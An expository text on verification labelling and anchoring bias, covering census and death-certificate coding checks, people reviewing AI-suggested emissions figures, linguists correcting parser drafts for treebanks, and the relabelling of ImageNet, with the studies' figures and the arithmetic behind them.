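Lyberg counts a code as wrong only if it doesn't fit the written answer. A dentist who writes "brain surgeon" should get the brain surgeon's code, because the coder can't know that the answer is false. Even under this rule, the correct code is sometimes uncertain. Experts disagree, and some coders who received the same forms twice changed more than 10% of their codes. To get reference labels, Statistics Sweden therefore had three skilled coders code the answers separately and took the code that at least two of them chose.

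### Checking with the first code in view

Dependent verification is an older name for verification labelling, in which the verifier sees the code assigned by the first coder (the production coder). Independent verification is production labelling done two or more times, and a decision rule then determines the final code.

To keep the second coder from seeing the first code, an office could mask it on the form, which was clumsy, or copy the forms, which was expensive. Lyberg thought it best to have coders write their codes on separate sheets and match them by computer.

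Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that dependent verifiers leave 50% of wrong codes unchanged. The office had largely taken dependent verification for granted until results from the US Census Bureau cast doubt on it. In 1967 it tested the method on 1965 census forms that verifiers had already checked, using three skilled coders to supply the reference labels. Each person's relationship to the head of the household was easy to code. In one sample, 19 of 1,147 relationship codes were wrong before verification and 9 afterwards, a reduction of 53%. Verifiers removed the smallest share of errors from the three-digit industry codes, which had the most errors. Of 548 industry codes, 80 were wrong before verification and 53 afterwards, a reduction of 34%.

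These percentages measure the net reduction in errors, so they can understate the share of errors that verifiers caught. A verifier who corrects 30 codes but changes 3 correct ones to wrong ones reduces the errors by 27. The reference labels were also less reliable where the three skilled coders split two to one. Lyberg warns that counting every departure from the majority as an error probably makes dependent verification look worse than it was.

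*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) counted missed errors and false alarms separately. This American study used 8,973 death certificates on which coders had turned doctors' descriptions into disease codes. Ten good coders were dependent verifiers, and six of the best coders in the unit supplied the reference labels. Of 1,180 wrong codes, the verifiers found 811 and missed 369, an undercorrection rate of 31%. They also rejected 357 correct codes, an overcorrection rate of about 1.3%. Some of those rejections were probably harmless, since a certificate could have more than one acceptable code and the verifiers could enter only one.

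The two kinds of mistake almost cancelled out. The verifiers reported 1,168 errors, an estimated error rate of 4.24%, which was very close to the true 4.27%. Comparing only these rates would make the checking look nearly perfect, even though 31% of the codes that the verifiers called wrong were right.

Ordinary dependent verification probably misses more than 31% of errors, because the verifiers in the study knew that someone would examine their work. In normal production, almost nobody reviewed verifiers' work, and the office paid cash awards for high volume. Earlier studies that Harris and French cite found that dependent verifiers missed 30% to 70% of errors, depending on how difficult the coding was. The office's own records also suggest that dependent verification misses errors. The office verified the 1973 certificates dependently and the 1974 certificates independently, with nearly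 the same staff and instructions, and the measured error rate rose from 2.5% to 3.2%. Coding quality probably hadn't fallen; checkers found more of the mistakes when they couldn't see the first code.

Even the experts found fewer errors when they could see other coders' codes. Two of the six experts checked each batch. One saw the codes assigned by the production coder and another coder, and the other saw no codes. After Harris and French removed the experts' own mistakes, the production coders' estimated error rate was 3.60% when the experts saw the codes and 4.27% when they didn't. The lower figure would be fairer if seeing the codes had reminded the experts of acceptable alternatives. Harris and French doubted this, because the experts listed more than one acceptable answer about as often with the codes (394 times) as without them (404 times). The same six people worked under both conditions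 on randomly allocated batches, so the gap is fairly good evidence that a visible code influences skilled coders too.

### Who should check whom

Offices usually gave the first coding to their weaker coders and the checking to their better ones. Lyberg argues for the reverse. Suppose the weaker coders make errors on 20% of items and the better ones on 10%, and verifiers from either group find half of the errors in the work they check. Then 10% of the final codes are wrong if the weaker coders go first (20% × 0.5), compared with 5% if the better coders do (10% × 0.5). Managers resisted the idea for what Lyberg considers psychological reasons.

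The result depends on the assumption that better coders are no better at checking. If the weaker coders find half the errors, the better ones would have to find more than 75% for the usual arrangement to leave fewer errors, because it starts with twice as many. Lyberg says the catch rate was in fact rather stable. The example also leaves out overcorrection. If weaker verifiers changed more than about 5.6% of the right codes to wrong ones, the five-point advantage would disappear (0.056 × 90% ≈ 5%). That is four times the rate among the death-certificate verifiers, though they were good coders.

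The same arithmetic applies when a model makes the first attempt. If reviewers find half of the model's errors however many it makes, halving its error rate halves the errors in the final labels. Without a better model, reviewers would have to find 75% of the errors to achieve the same reduction.

### Two coders, and sometimes a third

For the 1960 census, the US Census Bureau used three coders who worked independently. If at least two agreed, their code became final. If all three differed, the item needed special treatment. This method requires three codings for every item checked.

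The American and Swedish censuses of 1970 used a cheaper, sequential version. Two coders work first, and a third codes the item only if they disagree. When the first two agree they already form a majority, so the third coder couldn't have changed the result. If P is the chance that the first two agree, the average cost is:

codings per item = 2 + (1 − P)

If the two coders agree on 68% of items, like the two unaided annotators in the model of unexamined acceptance, each item needs an average of 2.32 codings instead of 3, a 23% reduction, and the final codes are the same. Real coders often agree on more items. In the death-certificate study, the production coder and a second coder agreed on 25,897 of 27,952 codes (92.6%), which would reduce the average to 2.07 codings per item.

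The sequential version does lose some information. When two coders outvoted a third on a death certificate, an expert working blind agreed with the majority in only about 80% of cases and with the outvoted coder in 23%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the expert sometimes accepted both codes. A two-to-one split is therefore a useful sign that a code is doubtful. In the sequential version, some items that would have split the coders never reach the third one, so they look as safe as the unanimous ones.

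Independent coders can also make the same mistake. An expert who reviewed all the codes put the production coders' error rate at 4.11%, but the rate dropped to 3.05% when Harris and French counted only errors on codes where the production coder and a second coder had disagreed. About a quarter of the errors were therefore on codes that both coders had chosen. In an example from Lyberg, coders are supposed to enter 111 for one diagnosis, but a later line in the instructions changes the code to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop reading at the first line outvote a third who reads on, and the careful coder is charged with an error. US health officials tested whether poor coders worsened the results of good ones in this way and found that they didn't, though Lyberg thinks it must happen now and then.

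Shared mistakes seem a smaller problem than deference. In one series of tests that Lyberg cites, an expert judged the majority's occupation code to be wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. By 1986 Statistics Sweden had more or less replaced dependent verification with independent verification, even though independent verification cost more, took longer and was slower to reveal that a coder's work was getting worse. Offices could limit the cost by sampling. The American death-certificate unit had two other coders independently code 10% of each batch, and recoded the whole batch if the production coder's error rate in the sample was above 5%.

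### Why checkers leave errors in place

The same problem affects listers, who go out to compile the lists of homes from which surveys draw their samples and often start from an existing list. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments on both coding and listing. Coders who checked existing codes missed at least 50% of the errors, while listers failed to add 19% of the homes missing from their lists. A missing home is perhaps easier to notice because the lister can see the building, whereas a coder has to work out the right code to recognize that the existing one is wrong.

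Four principles from research on dependent verification (saving effort, relying on shortcuts, liking the source and expecting a system to be logical) could each explain these misses, but they lead to different predictions. If effort matters, people should accept more wrong codes when rejecting takes longer. If shortcuts matter, early experience with a source should affect how people treat its later suggestions. If liking matters, people who like the source should accept more of its wrong codes than people who don't. If people expect the system to be logical, they should be more likely to miss errors that seem to follow a rule than obvious slips such as a misprinted number.

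### The emissions-table experiment

Beck and colleagues tested this account with 2,784 people recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a suggested figure attributed to "the AI". Companies report emissions under three headings: direct emissions (Scope 1), emissions from purchased electricity (Scope 2) and other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel (Scope 3). The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of task, and had reference labels from an earlier expert annotation.

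Everyone began with the same three tables. Half the participants saw only correct suggestions for these tables, and the other half saw only wrong ones. Seven more tables followed in random order, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones, and only these seven counted towards the results. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. Half of all participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers randomly assigned people to eight groups, one for each combination of these three conditions. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

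| Condition or characteristic | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to type the correct value | More | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without the requirement; no difference in the regression |
| First three suggestions all wrong | No meaningful change | Slightly more, possibly by chance | No meaningful change |
| Chance of a bonus | No meaningful change | Slightly more | No meaningful change |
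| Liked AI more | More | Fewer | Lower |

The early errors had almost no effect on how participants handled the later tables, though one might expect them to make people suspicious. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each table afresh. The test may also have been weak. The researchers describe no feedback between tables, so participants who missed the early errors had no reason to lose trust.

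The bonus was also a weak test. A typical participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, worth 7.5 pence on average, on top of a £1.95 fee. Beck and colleagues also think that people may already have been trying their best. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on tables with right ones, which suggests they weren't just clicking through. Because these times were so similar, a supervisor couldn't have found the wrong suggestions by looking for screens where people slowed down.

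Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The half of surveyed participants who liked AI less rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Those who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the people who liked AI more, so a project that recruits without asking about attitudes would probably get similar reviewers. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so people who are wary of AI may differ in other ways that make them better at the task. The result fits the principle about liking but doesn't prove it.

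Scepticism also had an advantage in this experiment because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. Suppose that sceptics catch u more percentage points of the wrong suggestions than other people, but reject o more points of the right ones. If a share s of the suggestions is right, the sceptics are more accurate when:

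(1 − s)u > so

Here s was 3/7, so sceptical reviewers produced more accurate labels if u was more than three-quarters of o. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, u would have to be more than 19 times o. A project with a good classifier could therefore get less accurate labels from sceptical reviewers, even though they would find more of the classifier's errors.

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, which belonged to another year or another scope. They caught only 31% of suggestions that broke the definitions of what to count, although the rules were shown at the bottom of every screen. If wrong year and wrong scope are treated as separate types and all four types are weighted equally, the undercorrection rate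 is about 33%, below Statistics Sweden's 50% and close to the 31% among the death-certificate verifiers. But this average depends heavily on the mix of errors, and a project whose model mostly misapplied definitions could expect something nearer 69%.

Misunderstanding the rules would explain both why participants missed the AI's errors in applying definitions and why they did even worse on a table from BlackBerry's report, where 79% rejected a correct suggestion. Judging that suggestion required knowing the difference between location-based Scope 2 emissions, which use the average for the local grid, and market-based ones, which reflect the electricity the company chose to buy. Participants may also have missed the AI's errors because people expect a system to be logical and assume it knew the rule, but that trust would have led them to accept the BlackBerry suggestion.

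### The cost of saying no

The clearest evidence about effort comes from the requirement to type a value, which the researchers assigned at random. It made people reject fewer suggestions and accept more wrong ones. Survey respondents similarly start to say no once they learn that a yes brings follow-up questions. The death-certificate verifiers had the same incentive to avoid work, because they had to retype a record only if they changed it. Harris and French mention this extra work as one reason dependent verification understates error rates.

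The effect on accuracy is less clear. In a descriptive comparison, Beck and colleagues report that people who had to type a value were right on 68% of tables, against 66% for the others (p = 0.028). They found no change in accuracy in the regression, which adjusts for other differences between participants. In the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, they still present the fall in corrections as a main finding. They report in the abstract that participants accepted wrong suggestions more often, but give no accuracy figure for this condition.

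More undercorrection and higher accuracy can occur together because the requirement also reduced overcorrection. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, and with U and O for the undercorrection and overcorrection rates:

accuracy = [4(1 − U) + 3(1 − O)] / 7

In a hypothetical case where U rose by 3 percentage points and O fell by 9, participants would average 0.12 fewer correct answers on the wrong suggestions and 0.27 more on the right ones, raising accuracy by about two percentage points. The BlackBerry table, apparently one of the three with right suggestions, left plenty of room for such a gain. Anything that discouraged people from rejecting suggestions would have helped them on that table, even if they understood it no better.

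The difference between 68% and 66% could be due to chance, since the researchers compared several outcomes across several conditions. The regression doesn't settle this, because it adjusts for time spent on the task. Having to type values could change that time, so the adjustment could hide part of the effect. The unadjusted comparison is more direct because the condition was randomised, but two points is too small a difference for a project to count on any gain. The shift towards acceptance is better supported, and it would matter most to someone using the reviewers to measure how often the AI is wrong.

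Effort may not be the only reason for that shift. One group could reject a suggestion without giving the right figure, while the other had to enter a value. Some participants in the second group may have doubted a suggestion but accepted it because they didn't know what to enter, which would also explain why overcorrection fell. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking a third group to type a fixed word after each rejection, which takes effort but no knowledge. Beck and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections.

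## Linguists who correct a parser's output

Part-of-speech tagging gives every word in a sentence a grammatical category. In "You need help", "you" is a pronoun, "need" is a verb and "help" is a noun. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation between them. Here "need" is the head of both "you", its subject, and "help", its object. Programs called taggers and parsers do this automatically, but they make mistakes, such as tagging "help" here as a verb.

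A treebank is a collection of sentences with these analyses attached. Developers use treebanks to train and score parsers. In many projects, a tagger or parser produces a draft and linguists correct it. This is verification labelling with a suggestion for every word, done by people with far more training than the online participants who checked emissions figures. The method is still in use. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) applies it to medieval Latin documents. According to *UD-English-CHILDES* (2025), which covers conversations with children, annotators find it easier to verify good parser output than to annotate from scratch.

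### The Penn Treebank experiment

The best-known evidence for correcting drafts comes from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of more than 4.5 million words of American English that a team at the University of Pennsylvania annotated between 1989 and 1992. Early in the project, four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tagged four texts of about 2,000 words each by hand, then corrected a tagger's output on four other texts. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) reported in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* that correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate than tagging by hand.

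| | Tagging by hand | Correcting a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Agreement between annotators | 92.8% | 95.9% |
| Agreement without one unusual text | – | 96.5% |
| Error rate | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The unusual text contained many symbols standing in for chemical formulas, and the guidelines didn't say how to tag them.

The gain in speed is large, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. According to an earlier and more detailed account of the experiment's design, *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990), everyone tagged by hand first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected drafts. They had also trained for fifteen hours on correcting and only six on tagging.

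The texts also differed, and those tagged by hand were probably harder. The tagger's output differed from the reference labels on 9.6% of their words, compared with 7.8% in the texts where annotators corrected its draft. Those corrections reduced the 7.8% to 4.0%. If annotators had removed the same share of differences from the harder texts, 4.9% would have remained, only half a point better than the 5.4% they achieved by hand.

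The reference labels may also have favoured correction. The team made them by converting the tags of an older collection, the Brown Corpus, and correcting the result by hand. The tagger had also learned from Brown Corpus tags. If a wrong tag from the Brown Corpus remained in the reference labels, the tagger could have reproduced it, and an annotator who left it unchanged would have been marked correct.

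The drop from 7.8% to 4.0% means about half of the draft's departures remained, which is close to Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb for dependent verification. This is again a net figure. The linguists still had many errors left to find, even though they knew the grammar and could see every word.

### Which annotators benefit

In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) tested drafts of different quality on two annotators who knew little about the Penn tags. The annotators tagged 50 sentences from scratch and later corrected machine-tagged drafts of the same sentences. A tagger with 96.4% accuracy produced half of the drafts, and one with 81.6% accuracy produced the rest.

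| | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker annotator, good draft | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Weaker annotator, poor draft | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Stronger annotator, good draft | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Stronger annotator, poor draft | 98.1% | 95.8% |

The weaker annotator gained from a draft that was better than their own work, as the model of unexamined acceptance predicts, and the stronger one lost from a draft that was much worse. Each row covers only about 500 words, so even the largest changes amount to 12 to 15 words. The annotators may also have remembered some sentences from the first round, which would make the drafts look more helpful than they were.

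Fort and Sagot attribute the stronger annotator's drop to lapses in concentration, because the missed errors were obvious. With the good draft, that annotator made fewer random mistakes but more of the tagger's typical ones, such as calling a past participle an adjective. Both annotators felt that without a draft they concentrated harder but were also more likely to overlook something.

People may pay more attention when they can tell that a draft is bad. *Pre-annotation Matters*, a study of an Alsatian dialect by Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, found that annotators adjusted their effort to how good they thought the draft was. The participants who checked emissions figures showed no such change after three wrong suggestions, but a linguist can see the errors in a badly parsed sentence without being told about them.

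Studies of medical text also found little harm. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2012) found in *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development* that drafts reduced neither agreement nor annotators' performance. In *Assisted annotation of biomedical text using rapTAT, an online learning-based tool*, drafts cut the workload by about half with no apparent loss of quality, and reviewers who had them agreed with each other more than those who worked manually.

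### Three sets of labels for the same sentences

A parser's draft can bias a treebank in that parser's favour, even if the finished labels are fairly accurate. To measure this bias, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, created three sets of reference labels for 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Their annotators were five MIT students majoring or minoring in linguistics, who had trained for two months and worked on a similar treebank for five months.

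For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned the students to five roles. One student annotated the sentence from scratch, and a second reviewed that annotation. A third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. The fifth later judged the results. Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a parser had produced the draft. To accept the analysis of a word, they had to delete a mark beside it, so they couldn't approve a draft by doing nothing.

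Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three sets using the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which a parser gives both the right head and the right relation. A parser that attaches "help" to "need" but doesn't label it as the object gets no credit for that word.

| Reference labels | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 |
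| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

These scores come from parsers published in 2013 and 2014, which were trained on web text and tested on learners' essays, so the scores are a poor guide to what parsers can do now. The differences between rows matter more. The parsers were practically tied on the human-based labels, but Turbo led by 4.3 points on labels made from its own output, and RBG led by 3.5 on labels made from its output. The winner of a competition between them would have depended on which one supplied the draft. The same inflation can occur when a language model suggests the labels.

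Including a second parser let the researchers divide the inflation into two parts. Turbo's score rose by 2.1 points when the reference labels came from corrected RBG output instead of human work. Reviewers correcting RBG's draft can't have been favouring Turbo in particular, so Berzak and colleagues interpret this rise as a bias towards analyses that parsers share. When Turbo supplied the draft, its score rose by another 4.7 points, which they interpret as a bias towards that parser's own output. For RBG, the two parts were 2.8 and 3.0 points.

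Simple copying can explain both parts. If reviewers accept a share a of the draft unexamined and otherwise produce the human-based labels, a parser that scores h against the human-based labels scores this against labels made from its own output:

score = a + (1 − a)h

Turbo's scores put a at about 0.39, and RBG's put it at 0.32. The two parsers gave the same head and relation for 87.34% of words, so a reviewer who copies Turbo usually matches RBG too. With a at 0.39, RBG should score about 84.1 on the Turbo-based labels (0.39 × 87.34 + 0.61 × 82.05), and it scored 84.86. The same calculation for Turbo on the RBG-based labels gives 83.9, and it scored 84.42. Most of the apparent bias towards shared analyses would therefore arise even if reviewers only deferred to the one draft they saw.

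The reviewers had to delete a mark beside every word, so they probably didn't skip 39% of the words. They may have looked at each analysis and found it plausible, which would affect the scores in the same way as skipping it. Some of the parser's analyses they accepted may also have been right where the human-based labels were wrong, so the scores alone can't show that the parser-based labels were worse.

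### The blind ranking

The fifth student therefore compared the three sets wherever they differed, seeing the options in random order and without knowing which set each came from. The judges preferred the human-based head to the Turbo-based one in 64% of 444 disagreements, and to the RBG-based one in 61% of 435. They also preferred the human-based relations and tags, though the preference over the RBG-based tags could have been due to chance.

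Berzak and colleagues then looked at the parser output that reviewers had approved but that differed from the human-based label.

| Judges preferred the human-based label for | Tag | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved output that only Turbo produced | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Approved output that only RBG produced | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Approved output that both parsers produced | 52% | 58% | 52% |

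When only one parser had produced an analysis, approving it was usually a mistake. When both had produced it, the judges were almost evenly divided on tags and relations, and clearly preferred the human-based label only for heads. Shared output therefore did little harm per case. But both parsers had produced 424 of the approved heads, while only one had produced the other 231, so the shared heads still accounted for about a third of the net preference for human work among these cases.

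Basing the labels on Turbo's output reduced their quality less than it inflated Turbo's score. If the judges always preferred the correct head, it made the labels worse on a net of about 1.8% of words (64% minus 36% of 444 disagreements, out of 6,979 words), while Turbo's score for heads alone rose by 4.6 points. Some sentences have two defensible analyses, and a reviewer who always keeps the parser's choice in those cases makes no mistake but still raises the parser's score.

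### Why the two studies disagree

The Penn team found that correcting a draft produced better labels than working from scratch, while Berzak and colleagues at MIT found the opposite. The most important difference is that at MIT a second person reviewed the labels made from scratch. The Penn experiment compared one person tagging with one person correcting. Berzak and colleagues also had one person correct the parser's output, but they compared the result with the reviewed labels, and they list the extra review as one of their changes to the Penn design. The review removes careless mistakes made by the first annotator.

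Both results can therefore be right. One person who corrects a parser's draft may do better than one person who works without a draft, but worse than two people who work without one. The MIT comparison also put more labour into the human-based labels, so it doesn't show how good the labels would have been if the same money had paid for two people to correct each draft.

Experience probably contributed too. The Penn annotators were at the start of their project, and the MIT students had been annotating for months. Fort and Sagot's results suggest that a draft helps people who don't yet know the tags well more than it helps people who do. The measures of quality also differed, since the Penn reference labels shared an origin with the tagger's training data, while the MIT judges compared labels blind.

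A Czech experiment supports the Penn team. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four annotators parse eight texts of 1,250 words. For each text, two annotators corrected a parser's draft and the other two worked from scratch. Everyone worked both ways, and no one saw the same text twice. This design avoids the differences in texts and practice that weaken the Penn comparison. Without any other help, annotators chose the right head for 96.5% of words in both conditions. Across the experiment, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average.

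The reference labels were fairly independent of the draft. The people who wrote the guidelines resolved every difference among the four versions of a text, so a parser error could enter the reference labels unnoticed only if both people working from scratch had made the same error. The result has a margin of roughly 1.3 points either way, so a loss as large as the 1.8 points estimated for the Turbo-based labels is unlikely. The Czech parser was also much more accurate than the MIT ones, with a labelled score of about 91 on similar text, so it gave annotators fewer errors to accept.

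Mikulová and colleagues conclude that drafts save time without reducing quality, and they recommend using them. This is reasonable advice for training data if the parser is good. It is less reassuring for a test set, because they didn't compare the parser's scores on labels made with and without drafts, and the MIT results show that those scores can rise by more than the quality falls.

### Agreement when everyone edits the same draft

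In the Czech experiment, agreement on relations rose from a kappa of 0.96 without drafts to 0.99 with them, while accuracy stayed about the same. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the increase to the draft's influence on annotators' judgements, an influence that kappa doesn't correct for.

Low agreement is still evidence of errors. If each word has one correct tag, at least one of two annotators who disagree must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. But two annotators can agree often and still have a high error rate.

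Berzak and colleagues measured agreement without a parser's influence by having two students separately annotate 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* articles. Two others each reviewed one version. The two versions matched on 94.78% of tags and 93.07% of heads before review, and on 95.65% and 94.17% after. Taggers had been scoring above 97% on these articles for over a decade, and the best parsers of 2016 found about 94.6% of heads. Berzak and colleagues observed that tagging had passed the level of human agreement and parsing had reached it.

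People may still have been more accurate than the programs. Two annotators who disagree on 4.35% of tags could each be right 97.8% of the time, which is above the 97.24% accuracy of one of the taggers that Berzak and colleagues cite. For heads, the corresponding figure is 97.1%, well above the parsers' accuracy. Berzak and colleagues also say that more training or clearer guidelines could raise human agreement.

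The taggers' scores also depended on reference labels that people had made by correcting another tagger's output. The Penn team had hoped to reduce errors to 1% by having several annotators correct each text and resolving their disagreements. According to *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, this never happened. A tagger trained on the Penn labels could therefore learn the first tagger's uncorrected errors and gain points for repeating them on the test set.

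Annotators don't always agree more when they start from the same draft. In *Digital Registrar* (2026), two pathologists edited the same language model's draft of data from cancer reports, then redid 196 cases without it. Kappa changed by an average of only 0.015, so the draft had added little to their agreement. But they may have remembered some cases, and stable agreement doesn't rule out an effect on accuracy. A better test for anchoring would check whether the pathologists' labels differed more from the draft when they couldn't see it.

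### Reviewing only where parsers agree

Based on their finding about shared output, Berzak and colleagues propose a compromise in which annotators review the analysis where several parsers agree and complete the rest from scratch. With the Turbo and RBG parsers, annotators would review about 87% of words and analyse the other 13% themselves. This should keep most of the time saved by a draft while avoiding the most harmful suggestions.

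They didn't test the scheme, and two parsers can agree on a wrong analysis. The two parsers agreed on 87.34% of words, but RBG matched the human-based labels on only 82.05%, so at least 5.3% of all words had a shared analysis that differed from the human-based one. The blind ranking suggests that many of these differences were harmless, but reviewers would still get the wrong analyses as suggestions. The completed words around a gap could also influence how an annotator fills it.

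The scheme works best if the parsers make different mistakes. Berzak and colleagues chose two parsers with different training methods, though both were trained on the same treebank. If a project used two parsers built on the same language model, they might agree mostly because of their shared training, and the scheme would then pass more of their errors to reviewers as trusted suggestions.

In the Tagalog project described in *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025), people annotated the sentences first. The team then trained a parser on those labels and prioritized reviewing the places where the parser disagreed with them. The parser couldn't anchor the first round of annotation because it didn't exist yet. It could direct reviewers to isolated slips, but it would tend to miss mistakes the annotators made consistently, because it would have learned to make them too.

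## Image labellers asked whether a named object is present

The workers who checked ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for more than a decade to compare image classifiers, could only say whether a photograph contained the object named at the top of the screen. Unlike a linguist correcting a parser's draft, they could not replace a wrong label with the right one.

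The most widely used version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its creators took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and entered each class name and its synonyms into several search engines. They also searched with the broader category added, as in "whippet dog". The query determined the only label a photograph could receive, so one that came back for "whippet" was either included as a whippet or left out.

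Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then saw grids of these photographs with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia. They ticked every photograph that contained the object, whatever else was in the scene. A photograph entered the dataset if a large enough majority ticked it. The workers were therefore verifying labels suggested by a search engine, and they did not know what the other 999 classes were.

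One ImageNet photograph has the official label "American Staffordshire terrier", but *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) prints it under a different label that looks just as plausible. ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds. A worker who sees this dog in a grid for a similar breed has little reason to leave the box empty, because the screen shows no name that fits better. The same worker might choose another breed from a list of all 24, so a yes means only that the label seemed acceptable by itself.

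### One label at a time, or several together

Tsipras and colleagues repeated the original task on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. Ten image classifiers each gave their five best guesses for every photograph. Together with the official label, these made about 14 different labels per photograph. Workers then did the task, which the researchers call "contains", for all of these labels. Nine workers completed each grid, which had 48 photographs and one class name. A label's selection frequency for a photograph is the share of workers who tick the photograph for that label. If seven of the nine tick a photograph for "Lhasa apso", the selection frequency is 0.78.

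Other workers then did a "classify" task. They saw one photograph with its most plausible labels side by side, always including the official one. They chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. This task covered the 6,761 photographs for which another label was still a serious candidate after the first task.

Workers in the "contains" task selected another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the 10,000 photographs, and at least half as often for more than 70%. Even when a photograph had only one object, they sometimes accepted as many as ten labels. They chose far fewer labels in the "classify" task.

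The 40% is probably a little too high. These photographs were in ImageNet because earlier workers had selected them often, so when new workers selected one rarely, chance was a likely reason. This makes official labels appear to be selected less often than they really are. Tsipras and colleagues tested for this effect by using five workers' answers instead of nine, which should make it larger, but the 70% figure hardly changed.

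### Habit, ignorance and several true answers

Some of the extra yeses were correct, because a photograph of a desk can contain both a keyboard and a mouse. The "classify" task identified 2,156 photographs with more than one object. Even if all of them were in the 40%, they would account for only a little over half of it. But counting objects misses cases where one object has two correct labels, as can happen because ImageNet has separate classes for "rifle" and "assault rifle", and for "laptop" and "notebook".

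Workers also confuse labels because they lack expertise. The "classify" task has no yes/no question, so yes-saying can't explain the confusion that remained in it. Workers' choice of main label matched the official one on only about 80% of photographs. For 650 photographs, most workers picked a different object as the main one, but workers also confused similar classes, especially dog breeds, more than an image classifier did. Ordinary annotators can't make some distinctions at all. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, describe a snake officially labelled "Saharan horned viper" that was really a sidewinder, a species that looks almost identical. They confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

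The evidence for yes-saying is weaker, partly because the rules account for some of the drop in accepted labels between the two tasks. Each worker could accept all 14 labels in the "contains" task, but in the "classify" task each of nine workers named one main label, so at most four labels could get two or more votes. Typically, fewer than five of the 14 labels had a high selection frequency, so workers weren't accepting everything.

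The quality checks may have raised these frequencies. Every grid included at least five control photographs that already had the label in question. The researchers threw out 3,617 of 35,406 completed grids because workers had ticked too few controls, but they describe no check for workers who ticked too many photographs. The checks therefore filtered out people who habitually left boxes empty but not those who habitually ticked them. Control photographs that plainly lacked the object would have caught habitual ticking, and asking some workers to tick the photographs without the object would have measured it, as reversed statements do in surveys.

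The experiment separates photographs with several objects from the rest, and shows that people confuse similar classes even when they can compare the names. It can't show how many of the extra yes answers for single-object photographs came from a habit of agreeing and how many from not knowing the classes. Tsipras and colleagues fairly call the original question "somewhat leading", but a worker who knew every breed could have answered it correctly.

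Whatever the cause, workers filtered out few of the search engines' mistakes, though this doesn't mean most labels are wrong. The classifiers distinguished well between some pairs of classes that workers couldn't tell apart, which suggests that the search engines had kept those classes separate. For other pairs, no classifier did much better than chance, probably because the searches had mixed the classes and the workers hadn't noticed.

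### Relabelling with the alternatives in view

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to score classifiers. They used six models to generate candidate labels. Where all six models' predictions matched the official label, they kept it without asking raters. For each of the other 24,889 photographs, five raters saw up to eight labels at once and answered yes, no or maybe to each. A yes or a no meant that the rater was at least 95% sure.

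This is still verification labelling, but raters could compare the labels, accept several as correct and say when they were unsure. The new labels changed one object from "quill" to "feather boa" and another from "passenger car" to "school bus". The researchers combined the answers using a statistical method that estimates each rater's error rate. For animals, they counted the official label as a sixth rater's answer, because the searches had often drawn on expert websites. The final set had 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs, after the researchers dropped 3,163 photographs that had no label.

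Under the new scoring, a classifier is right if its best guess is any of the accepted labels.

| | Score on official labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 79.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| BiT-L | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| NoisyStudent-L2 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The official labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

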